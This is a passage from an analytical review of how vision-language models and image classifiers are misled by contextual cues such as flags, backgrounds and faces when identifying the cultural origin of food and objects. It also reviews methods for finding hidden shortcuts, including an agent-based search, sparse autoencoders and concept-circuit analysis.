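Adding a second dish seems to change the answers mostly because it adds another object, although the researchers conclude that cultural signals, and not visual content alone, caused the changes. A dish from some country raised the average entropy by 0.45, and a neutral object, such as a teddy bear or a pair of scissors, raised it by 0.38, about 85% as much. In four of the ten models, including GPT-5, neutral objects made the answers less consistent than dishes did.

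Backgrounds had a much larger effect, but the neutral objects are a poor control for them because an apple beside a plate leaves most of the picture white, while a street fills it. The editing also changed the food. The plain pictures were supposed to show the dish from above, but the instructions for adding backgrounds were to rotate it to the angle seen by someone sitting at the table, add shadows and repair the plate. Each dish also had only four plain pictures but 50 with a background. If the researchers calculated entropy over the pictures of each dish, it could not exceed 2 for the plain ones but could be much higher for those with backgrounds.

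There is no control in which the same editor adds a neutral background, such as a forest or a car park. If such a background lowered accuracy as much as a street in Japan does, most of the drop would come from clutter and editing.

Other results from CultureMix separate the two explanations better. Clutter can make a model's answers worse, but it wouldn't explain why models name the country shown in the background. The models were also most accurate when the distractor came from the dish's own country, less accurate when it came from another country on the same continent, and least accurate when it came from a different continent. If clutter were the only problem, the distractor's origin should not matter.

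A model that sometimes copied the distractor's country would be right whenever the dish came from the same country, which explains the first step. Copying doesn't explain the second step, because a copied answer is equally wrong for a neighbouring country and a distant one. A model that recognised only the region of the background could produce the second step, since it would sometimes guess the correct country by luck if the dish came from that region too. Dishes from the same continent may also be easier to identify.

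A single colour or texture is unlikely to be responsible, because streets and landmarks look different but had similar effects. When the picture also contained a second dish, average accuracy was 15.0% with landmarks and 14.1% with streets. Most likely, clutter makes the answers less stable, and many of them then shift towards the country shown in the background. The models have therefore learned more than surface features. What they have learned about the background is usually true, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in France, but they mistakenly apply it to the pad thai.

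### Real photographs and training on mixed pictures

Edited pictures might exaggerate the problem, so Kim, Park and colleagues also collected 100 real photographs of several dishes on one table. Half the photographs showed dishes from one country, and half mixed dishes from different countries. The models named the right country for 69.4% of dishes when each dish was cropped out and shown alone, 76.3% when the other food in the photograph came from the same country, and 60.9% when it did not.

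The two Qwen models accounted for most of that last drop. The 8B version fell from 73.1% on the cropped dishes to 37.5% next to foreign food, and the 32B version fell from 65.8% to 35.6%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 69.4% to 67.0%. The two kinds of photograph also showed different dishes, about 100 in each group, so the dishes in the mixed photographs may have been harder.

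The researchers then trained two small open models on 5,000 CultureMix pictures, starting with dishes alone and adding distractors step by step. On new dishes with a background, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 8.6% in Ovis2.5-9B and from 2.1% to 4.2% in InternVL3-8B, though the answers became more consistent. The researchers divided the pictures by dish, so the same 50 backgrounds probably appeared in both training and testing. The models may have learned to ignore those backgrounds, and a fair test would use new ones.

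Telling the models to concentrate on the food raised accuracy by half a point or less on the same pictures. Asking them to reason step by step sometimes made them do worse, because they gave the background even more weight in their written reasoning. The supplement to *World in a Frame* also reports only modest gains from prompting a larger model, InternVL3-38B.

### Flags in the corner

A flag is a purer cue than a street because it identifies a country and adds little else. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) added flags and landmarks to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. In the simpler version, they pasted a flag into the top right corner, a landmark into the bottom left, or both, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the other version, an image generator put the object into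 a new scene containing the cue.

The questions asked for the object's original name and country of origin. Some cues came from a country close to the object's own, and others from one far away. The table shows the results for pasted flags. The share of answers that named the flag's country is calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Correct, no flag | Correct, distant flag | Named distant flag's country | Correct, nearby flag | Named nearby flag's country |
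|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 12% | 49.8% | 38% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 51.7% | 28% | 35.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 21% | 34.1% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 27% | 31.3% | 63% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 37.1% | 42% | 31.4% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 56% | 19.4% | 77% |

Gemini named the distant flag's country in about 21% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only two points, so most of those answers would presumably have been wrong without the flag too. Gemini seems to have followed a distant flag mainly when it didn't recognise the object. A neighbouring country's flag had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 31 points. Models confuse neighbouring countries even without a flag, which explains some of the answers in the last column but not the fall in accuracy.

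Averaged over the models, pasted landmarks of similar size lowered accuracy by at most 6.9 points, compared with 18.4 for flags. Covering a corner of the picture therefore does not by itself explain the effect of a flag. A stricter control would be the flag of an invented country, with the same colours and shapes as real flags but no meaning.

Generated scenes lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on average, about twice as much as pasted cues (8.4 points). Damage from the editing probably explains part of that drop. When the generator placed objects near a distant country's landmark, GPT-5's accuracy with high reasoning fell by about 14 points, but only about 8% of its answers named the landmark's country, so at least six of the 14 points must have another cause. Irawan and colleagues rated a sample of 130 generated pictures 4.49 out of 5 on average, with clothing the least realistic, but a picture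 can look natural and still show the garment inaccurately.

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* also examines attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the question or answer draws on each part of the picture. In one example, Qwen3-VL-30B gave a Brazilian flag far more attention than the dish of adobo it was asked about. Much of the attention to the picture came from words about geography, instructions to the model and some common function words. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that told the model to judge the object rather than the cues around it. This often moved attention back to the object, but the improvement was inconsistent, and in one clothing example the new prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

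Attention maps are as ambiguous as heatmaps. Irawan and colleagues also chose this model because its errors closely followed the distractors, so other models may show the pattern less clearly.

### The person eating the food

A conflict test on stereotypes about people uses a face as the distractor. For *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) built MixCuBe, a set of 2,500 pictures. They collected photographs of people with food, clothing or festivals from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They then used an image generator to make four new versions of each photograph, with the person looking African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. People checked that the edits had preserved the food, clothes or decorations.

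The researchers asked GPT-4o, GLM-4v-Plus and an InternVL model where the object came from. Accuracy was 7.6 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. When the new person resembled the majority in that country, such as a Caucasian person in a British picture, accuracy was only 2.0 points lower.

This comparison roughly controls for editing, since every version went through the same generator. Replacing a face lowers the score by about two points even when the ethnicity fits, and the rest of the drop depends on which ethnicity the tester chose. But the generator had less to change when the new person resembled the old one. An image of a Korean edited into a different Korean may look cleaner than one edited into a South Asian, so the control may underestimate the damage from editing. The paper mentions remaining artefacts as a possible cause of the drop.

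The largest gap was 58 points, for GPT-4o on one of the less well represented cultures. The true gap is probably smaller, because this was the most extreme of 180 comparisons (three models, five countries, three kinds of object and four ethnicities), and each used only about 33 original pictures if the originals were divided evenly. Even with so few pictures, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 58 points.

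For the United Kingdom and the United States, the losses stayed below 15 points in every comparison except some of InternVL's on British festivals. They were larger for Azerbaijan and Myanmar, especially in GPT-4o. InternVL appeared more stable, but its accuracy on some of these objects was below 20% to begin with, so it could not fall much further. Azerbaijani dishes also resemble those of neighbouring countries. The models could often name a plov or a kebab without identifying Azerbaijan as the labelled country, and in such cases a face may have determined the answer.

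South Korea doesn't fit this explanation. The models usually identified the country in 80% to 100% of the original Korean pictures, so they recognized these objects well. Yet the accuracy of all three fell considerably on Korean food and festivals when the person looked South Asian, and much less with the other ethnicities.

The paper doesn't report how often replacing the face in a picture led a model to name a country that people associate with the new face. In one example, a model called a Cornish pasty a large dumpling from China after an East Asian girl replaced a Caucasian boy. MixCuBe would be strong evidence of a stereotype about which people eat which foods if most errors were like this, but distorted food would be the better explanation if the answers were scattered over unrelated countries. Counting the countries in the existing answers would settle this without new pictures.

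### Recognising a dish and placing it

A model that can name a dish may still fail to identify the region it comes from. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, using 587 dishes, 200 of them Chinese, with photographs of each cooking step. On questions with four options, such as matching a picture to a recipe, the best models answered 94% to 97% correctly. Models did much worse at choosing which of four regional Chinese cuisines a dish came from. The best two, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 56.1%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote of human annotators.

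The models placed 78.4% of Sichuan dishes correctly, but only 29.5% of Shandong dishes and 18.8% of Anhui dishes. Sichuan food is often red with chilli oil, while Anhui's braised ham and bamboo shoots have no equally obvious marker. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models rely on visual shortcuts. That is plausible, but a model that defaulted to Sichuan when nothing else stood out would also do well on Sichuan dishes. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by counting how often the models mislabel dishes without chilli oil as Sichuan.

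The researchers then replaced the pictures with the dishes' names, leaving out words that revealed the cuisine. Accuracy rose by 17.5 points in Qwen3.6-Plus, 11.6 in GPT-5 and 7.4 in Kimi K2.6, to between 67% and 70%. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot use it when they see a picture. A simpler explanation is that the models often don't recognise the exact dish, and the name tells them what it is. One could check this by asking a model to name each dish first, then scoring only the dishes it named correctly. If it still placed those poorly, the problem would be in connecting the picture to the knowledge.

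Zeng and colleagues also found that wrong answers fell within a group of related cuisines about as often as random guesses would. They argue that a model with partial knowledge should confuse Cantonese food with Hakka food more often than with food from the north-east. But even Kimi K2.6 made only about 166 errors. Chance alone can move the share of related errors by about six points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate tendency to confuse related cuisines.

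A single museum object can contain a similar conflict, because makers often copy foreign styles. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to describe the origins of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a serving dish but still assigned the dish to European culture. The researchers found that such answers tend to follow the style an object resembles.

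### Whether newer models do better

Newer models recognise dishes better. Irawan and colleagues report that GPT-5 named 92.7% of dishes and 78.4% of countries correctly when choosing from a list on *WorldCuisines*, an earlier set of questions about food. The best previous results, from GPT-4o, were 88.4% and 66.5%.

They may also resist distractors better. Adding a nearby country's flag lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 34 points and that of GPT-5 with high reasoning by about 17. Irawan and colleagues' figures suggest that reasoning helped, although they write that it brought no significant benefit. With that flag in the picture, GPT-5 scored 49.8% with high reasoning and 35.1% with minimal reasoning, but without the flag the two settings were only about three points apart. Each figure comes from 211 pictures, so a gap of almost 15 points is unlikely to be chance.

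Later models show no clear further progress on related tasks. In CulturalMenuBench, GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 and 86.9% for people. On the regional cuisines, GPT-5.1 scored 48.1% from the photograph of the finished dish, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5. In Pothen, GPT-5.4-mini identified the culture of 59.1% of objects and GPT-4.1-mini 60.3%. None of these tasks adds a distractor, and neither CultureMix nor the flag test includes a model released in 2026, so these results don't show how much a misleading background still affects current models.

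### When following the context is sensible

The models in these tests may be behaving reasonably. A dish photographed in Seoul is more often Korean than one photographed in Rome, so a model that ignored the setting would lose useful evidence. WorldCuisines supports this, since models did better when the question gave the correct location and worse when it gave a misleading one.

Context should affect a model's answer more when the object is less clear. As in the basketball calculation, a cue multiplies the odds set by the rest of the picture. Suppose a street in Seoul multiplies the odds of a Korean dish over any foreign one by 20 (an invented figure). For a dumpling that looks equally Korean and Chinese, the street raises the probability of "Korean" from 50% to 95%. For a pizza whose appearance favours Italy by 1,000 to 1, the street lowers the odds to 50 to 1, which still leaves Italy at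 98%. A model that combines the evidence correctly should therefore change its answer about the dumpling but not about the pizza.

Gemini's response to the flags of distant countries fits this pattern, since it seems to have followed them mostly when it would have been wrong anyway. Flags of nearby countries had more influence, which also fits, because a neighbouring country is often a plausible origin. In CultureMix, models tended to change their answers more for dishes on which they were already inconsistent. But they also often changed their answers for some dishes on which they had been consistent, which is harder to defend.

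The wording of the question matters too. A street is good evidence of where someone took the photograph, but it says something about a dish's origin only by helping to identify the dish. Once a model knows that the food is pad thai, the Eiffel Tower should make no difference:

P(origin | dish, place) = P(origin | dish).

Models break this rule in the flag test. With a nearby flag pasted in, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the object correctly in 47.4% of pictures but the country in only 34.1%, so in at least 13% of pictures it named the object and still got the country wrong. Without a flag, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.4%. The scoring accepted partial names, so the model may not have fully identified some of these objects, but in many of these pictures the flag probably led it to the wrong country even though it recognised the object.

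A pasted flag is also unusual context. Menus and recipe sites often put a flag next to a dish to show where it comes from, so a model could reasonably use the flag as a label. A landmark behind the table is a fairer test of whether a model confuses a dish with its surroundings.

Conflict tests also make context look less useful than it is, because most of their pictures contain a mismatch. In the real photographs from CultureMix, food from the same country raised accuracy by 6.9 points and food from another country lowered it by 8.5. If those figures hold in general, using the other dishes as context improves accuracy overall when they come from the same country more than about 55% of the time, as they probably do on most tables.

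However, using the surroundings to identify food helps someone eating Korean food in Korea but hurts a Korean restaurant in Paris. The harm is greater for unfamiliar cultures, because a model that is worse at recognizing a dish is likely to depend more on its surroundings. In the flag test, GPT-5's accuracy fell most in parts of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

The same calculation would justify using a person's face. If most people who eat kimchi in photographs are East Asian, an East Asian face makes kimchi more likely. Using the face to identify an unclear dish could therefore be a reasonable guess as well as a stereotype. But when the food is clearly Korean, the face adds no useful information, and a model that changes its answer because a South Asian person is eating it is giving the stereotype more weight than the visible food.

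## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has suspected

A tester who pastes a flag next to a dish already suspects that the flag will mislead the model. Embedding association tests, concept activation vectors and counterfactual pairs also start from a guess. All of these tests can find only cues that someone has thought of, and classifiers sometimes rely on cues that hardly anyone would suspect.

One such shortcut is a watermark on pictures of cardboard boxes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has such a watermark. A ResNet-50 network recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all objects. When the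 researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

Adding a watermark in Chinese characters lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by 26.7 points. The average probability of "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points, so most of the new errors probably came from something other than this shortcut, such as the characters covering the object. CLIP also uses the watermark. In three versions, it raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight of the 50 test pictures. The cue connects Chinese writing with a product, but that alone doesn't make it a stereotype.

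Testing every possible cue isn't practical. For *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) extracted 368,170 candidate words and phrases from descriptions of ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 classes, that makes about 368 million cue-label pairs. Testing them all at one second each would take almost 12 years, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 368,000 false alarms.

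A model's errors can point to a cue, but only if the test pictures include exceptions. If every firefighter in them stands beside a fire truck, a model that uses the firefighter to recognise the truck will make no mistakes.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model guess which visual attributes a classifier relies on. Their agent, SAIA, receives a classifier and a label. It can look up the ImageNet pictures that score highest for the label, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and run the classifier on all of them.

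In one run, SAIA concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. To check this, a separate copy of the language model wrote ten descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The classifier's average scores for the two sets were too close for SAIA to stop there, and the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis and began another round. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and runs at most ten, which cost about $3 in total.

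To measure how well this works, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 types of known dependency. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. One bus detector, for example, returns its full score for a red bus and a reduced score for a bus of any other colour. Other detectors favour ceramic vases, birds on a beach or keyboards that someone is typing on.

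Nearly half of the planted dependencies involve people, and all of these concern gender or age. Half of them follow familiar associations, such as aprons on women or glasses on older people. The other half reverse such associations, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. None involves race or nationality, although FairFace, which the researchers used to detect gender and age, also covers race.

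The main test measures how often SAIA's description correctly predicts whether the classifier will give a new picture a high or low score. This accuracy generally rose from round to round and ended well above that of three simpler methods, including an agent that didn't check its conclusions. SAIA's advantage was smaller in a second comparison, in which GPT-4 read the true dependency and chose which of two descriptions was closer to it. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so an agent built on a current model might do considerably better.

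Scores were lower for the reversed dependencies than for the familiar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's prior associations limited the hypotheses it generated. The image generator was also biased, almost always producing a man when SAIA's prompt described a person wearing a tie. If every picture shows a man, comparing them can't reveal that the classifier depends on men. Even when the researchers made the generator draw only men, SAIA still found that a tie detector depended on them, but it needed more rounds. SAIA's instructions also pointed it toward this kind of bias by listing race, gender and age among the biases to consider.

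SAIA found both cues in four of five detectors that required two cues together, but in only one of five that responded to either one alone. For a detector that responded to wooden benches or benches on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. This weakness matters for stereotypes because a flag, a hat and a face may each be enough to produce the same label.

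The researchers also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, and then checked SAIA's findings on real photographs. The table gives the average score with and without the cue that SAIA reported.

| Model and label | Reported cue | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "teacher" | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, "scientist" | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
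| YOLOv8, "biker" | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, "pedestrian" | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by about 100, so even a difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds of "teacher" by about seven if the other labels' scores stay the same. YOLOv8's differences on real photographs are much larger, but those photographs may also differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are.

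These cues are places and camera angles, and a classroom is reasonable evidence that someone is a teacher. SAIA reported no link between "scientist" and a gender or race, but that doesn't show that CLIP has none, because the search ends once one cue predicts the scores well enough.

### Reading the model's internal features

SAIA works from the classifier's scores. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead list the features it computes and look for any that shouldn't matter. Single units are hard to read because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation x as a longer list of features h, most of them zero for any one picture. Training minimises

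‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|,

where x̂ is the representation rebuilt from the features. The first term makes the features preserve the information in x. The second makes it costly to use many features at once, so each one tends to take on a single meaning.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to remove a shortcut from a skin cancer classifier. Half of the benign growths in its data appeared with coloured bandages, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. A ResNet-50 classifier recognised 33.5% of malignant growths photographed with a bandage. The researchers labelled 25 pictures from each combination of diagnosis and bandage, found the 1% of the autoencoder's features that correlated most with bandages, and set them to zero. Accuracy on malignant growths with bandages rose to 74.9%. With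 AlexNet, an older network, it rose only from 38.6% to 52.8%.

This procedure removes a shortcut that someone has already identified, since the tester has to label the pictures that contain it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for shortcuts without such labels. They trained a related network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can influence later layers of a vision transformer. The strength of the connection between two features is

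w(s → t) = (what s adds to the layers in between) · (what t responds to).

The result is a map of how features influence one another, which the researchers call a concept circuit. For each class, they find the feature that contributes most to the label. They then look for features that connect strongly to it but rarely occur with it in pictures of that class from ImageNet and two other collections. Using this rule on a transformer trained on ImageNet, they flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

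The connections affect the model's answers. Removing the ten most important features for a class lowered CLIP's average accuracy on 50 classes from 60% to 22%, while removing random features did not lower it. The evidence that the rule finds shortcuts is weaker, because Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two classes, and an earlier study had already reported both shortcuts.

The rule could also miss a common stereotype, because it treats a feature as causal if it is both influential and frequent. Since 53% of ImageNet's basketball pictures show at least one Black person, a feature for dark skin might count as a genuine part of "basketball", even if the network used it unfairly. The outcome would depend on how often Black players appear in the other two collections.

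Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a model's mistakes to look for its shortcuts. They cut pictures into patches and split the model's response to them into a small number of features, usually ten per class. For each misclassified picture, they use the gradient to find the change in the representation that would correct the answer, and record which features this change switches on or off. They reason that a picture of a waterbird already shows the bird's own features, so correcting a missed waterbird will mostly add a missing shortcut, such as the sea, while correcting a landbird mistaken for a waterbird will mostly remove the sea.

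The score of a feature is the average of

(times switched on − times switched off) ÷ (number of missed waterbirds)

and

(times switched off − times switched on) ÷ (number of landbirds called waterbirds).

In an invented example, the correction switches the "sea" feature on for 70 of 100 misclassified waterbirds and off for 4, which gives a score of (70 − 4)/100 = 0.66. It switches the feature off for 30 of 50 misclassified landbirds and on for 2, which gives (30 − 2)/50 = 0.56. The average is 0.61, above the 0.55 at which Vitry and colleagues flag a feature. In tests with coloured handwritten digits, they report that no feature scored above 0.7 in networks that had learned no colour shortcut, so a feature that scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be a false alarm.

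Their most interesting result comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men. Classifiers trained on it to recognise blond hair often fail on blond men, and researchers usually describe the shortcut as gender. But the features this method flagged had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other features. The patches that activated them most seemed to show the shape and length of hair.

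The classifier may therefore rely on a surface feature that is more common in women. Alternatively, the researchers say, a method that works with small patches may be unable to represent gender as one feature because gender is visible across the whole face. Counterfactual pairs could help decide between these explanations. If lengthening a blond man's hair corrected the answer as often as replacing him with a long-haired woman, hair length would explain the error.

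### Searching with words and scores

BEE, the method introduced in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, finds shortcuts that already have names. It needs the training pictures and a vision-language model such as CLIP. A captioning model describes the pictures, and a program extracts phrases from the descriptions and discards those that refer to a class. BEE then trains one set of weights w per class on CLIP's representations of the pictures, starting from CLIP's representation of the class name. Since phrases and weights share the same space, it can compare them directly:

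score(class, phrase) = w(class) · phrase − lowest w(any class) · phrase.

The subtraction keeps phrases that are close to every class from ranking highly. BEE doesn't need misclassified pictures, so it can find a shortcut even if the data contain no exceptions to it.

One of the phrases it found for "fire truck" was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, and checked that none showed a fire truck. Accuracy fell from 100% on the first set to 5.3% on the second, where the classifier labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck". The extra people might explain why it missed the bird, but not why it so consistently chose "fire truck".

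Other ImageNet networks made fewer mistakes on the same pictures. When a peafowl appeared beside firefighters, a ResNet-50 named the peafowl in 30.1% of pictures with an older set of trained weights and 80.1% with a newer set. The largest vision transformers scored above 99%. The shortcut is therefore common but avoidable, even for networks that learn the same 1,000 classes.

On CelebA, the phrases that BEE linked to hair that isn't blond included "man", a group, with a score of 0.123, and "hat", a surface feature, with 0.122. These scores are too close for the ranking to show which of the two the classifier uses.

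BEE's scores could also reflect associations that CLIP had before training. The weights for "crossword" start at CLIP's representation of that word, which may already be close to "reading a newspaper". If CLIP already placed "basketball" near "Black man", BEE could report a link that the new training data didn't cause. Subtracting each phrase's score at the start of training would separate these earlier associations from the ones learned in training.

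UNBOX needs even less access, using only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so it would work on a commercial service (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, *UNBOX*, 2026). It starts with a description such as "a picture of a random object", generates the picture and records the probability of the chosen label. One language model then suggests how to change the description, depending on whether the probability is rising or falling, and another rewrites it. UNBOX also tests single words from the most successful descriptions and keeps the best five.

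In a test with 30 ImageNet classes, these words identified the correct class 64% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 49% for a vision transformer, compared with about 3% for guessing. This measures how well UNBOX recovers a class, but not how well it finds shortcuts. Carnemolla and colleagues note that a classifier's heavy reliance on a shortcut may even lower the score. Their examples of shortcuts include water and marine animals for "snorkel" and typing for "space bar".

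UNBOX works poorly when a cue is hard to put into words. It failed on howler monkeys, whose ImageNet pictures often contain dense foliage with subtle textures. It is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full 1,000-step search takes more than four hours for one label.

### Tests on birds, hair colour and people

The papers on all these methods except SAIA report how much correcting the classifier with the method's findings improves accuracy on Waterbirds, and three also report this for CelebA. The table gives accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as waterbirds on land or blond men, before and after the correction.

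| Method | Correction | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitry and colleagues | Remove flagged features | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.4% → 53.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Remove background features | 48% → 71% | Not tested |
| Ahsan and colleagues (ResNet-50) | Remove labelled features | 67.9% → 83.3% | Not tested |
| Păduraru and colleagues | Retrain the last layer | 43.2% → 57.9% | 9.6% → 10.4% |
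| Carnemolla and colleagues | Retrain with estimated groups | 62.6% → 88.6% | 47.7% → 90.0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models, training data and corrections differ. BEE had the hardest task because every exception, including all blond men, was removed from its training pictures. Its correction helped on birds but hardly at all on people.

The CelebA gain from gradient probes could be due to chance. Removing random features instead of the flagged ones gave a lower average, 45.4%, but the results varied by about 18 points between runs.

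UNBOX's strongest result is on people, where its correction matches a standard method that is given each person's gender. However, the correction relies on another vision-language model's descriptions of generated pictures that the classifier had confidently labelled. If the generator usually draws blond celebrities as women, "woman" will appear in those descriptions even if the classifier ignores gender. To rule this out, a tester could compare them with descriptions of blond celebrities who got low scores from the classifier.

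Neither Waterbirds nor CelebA tests for a link with race or nationality, and BEE wasn't designed to measure fairness, according to its developers. A method that can identify water behind a duck as a shortcut may also identify a landmark behind a dish. A group of people is harder to isolate because no single cue defines it, though many suggest it.

The words available to a search also limit what it can find. BEE can report a group only if the captions mention it, and captioning models often leave race out, as BLIP did for every white person in Wolfe and Caliskan's test. A language model that proposes hypotheses could instead suggest familiar stereotypes first, or it could avoid naming groups because its developers trained it to be careful about them. Adding a fixed list of nationalities and ethnic groups to the search for every label would reduce both problems. This would take little extra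 computation with BEE, since 200 groups and 1,000 classes need only 200,000 more scores.

A person still has to decide which cues are illegitimate. A search on the label "doctor" might return both "stethoscope" and "man". Neither defines a doctor, and both may improve accuracy on the available pictures. Objecting to "man" but not to "stethoscope" requires knowing what the classifier is for and which generalisations about people are unfair.

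### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Removing one illegitimate cue may not be enough. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this with UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars. The background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%. A network that stops using the background can still classify 95% of the training pictures correctly by relying on the second object.

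The researchers found that many methods for suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on another. The carton watermark is an example from real pictures. Adding it raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points in an ordinary ResNet-50, but by 52 points in one trained on pictures with altered textures to stop it from relying on texture. The 12-point difference is only six pictures, so this example would be weak evidence by itself.

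The same could happen with a stereotype. If a developer suppressed a basketball classifier's use of skin colour, the classifier might learn to rely more on jerseys or arena lighting. If those cues are more common in pictures of Black players, they would act as proxies, and the classifier's errors could still correlate with race.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed training classifiers on pictures with each known shortcut altered, and report that this reduces reliance on several shortcuts without increasing reliance on others. Developers must know which kinds of shortcut exist to use this method, so it depends on a successful search.

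Later work suggests that multiple shortcuts remain difficult. Larger models did no better in Sarridis and colleagues' test with two misleading cues, and SAIA usually missed at least one of two cues when either was enough on its own. The Waterbirds results above measure reliance on one known cue, the background, so they wouldn't show whether a correction had increased reliance on another. After each correction, a developer would need to repeat the search on the changed model and test the likely proxies with counterfactual pairs.
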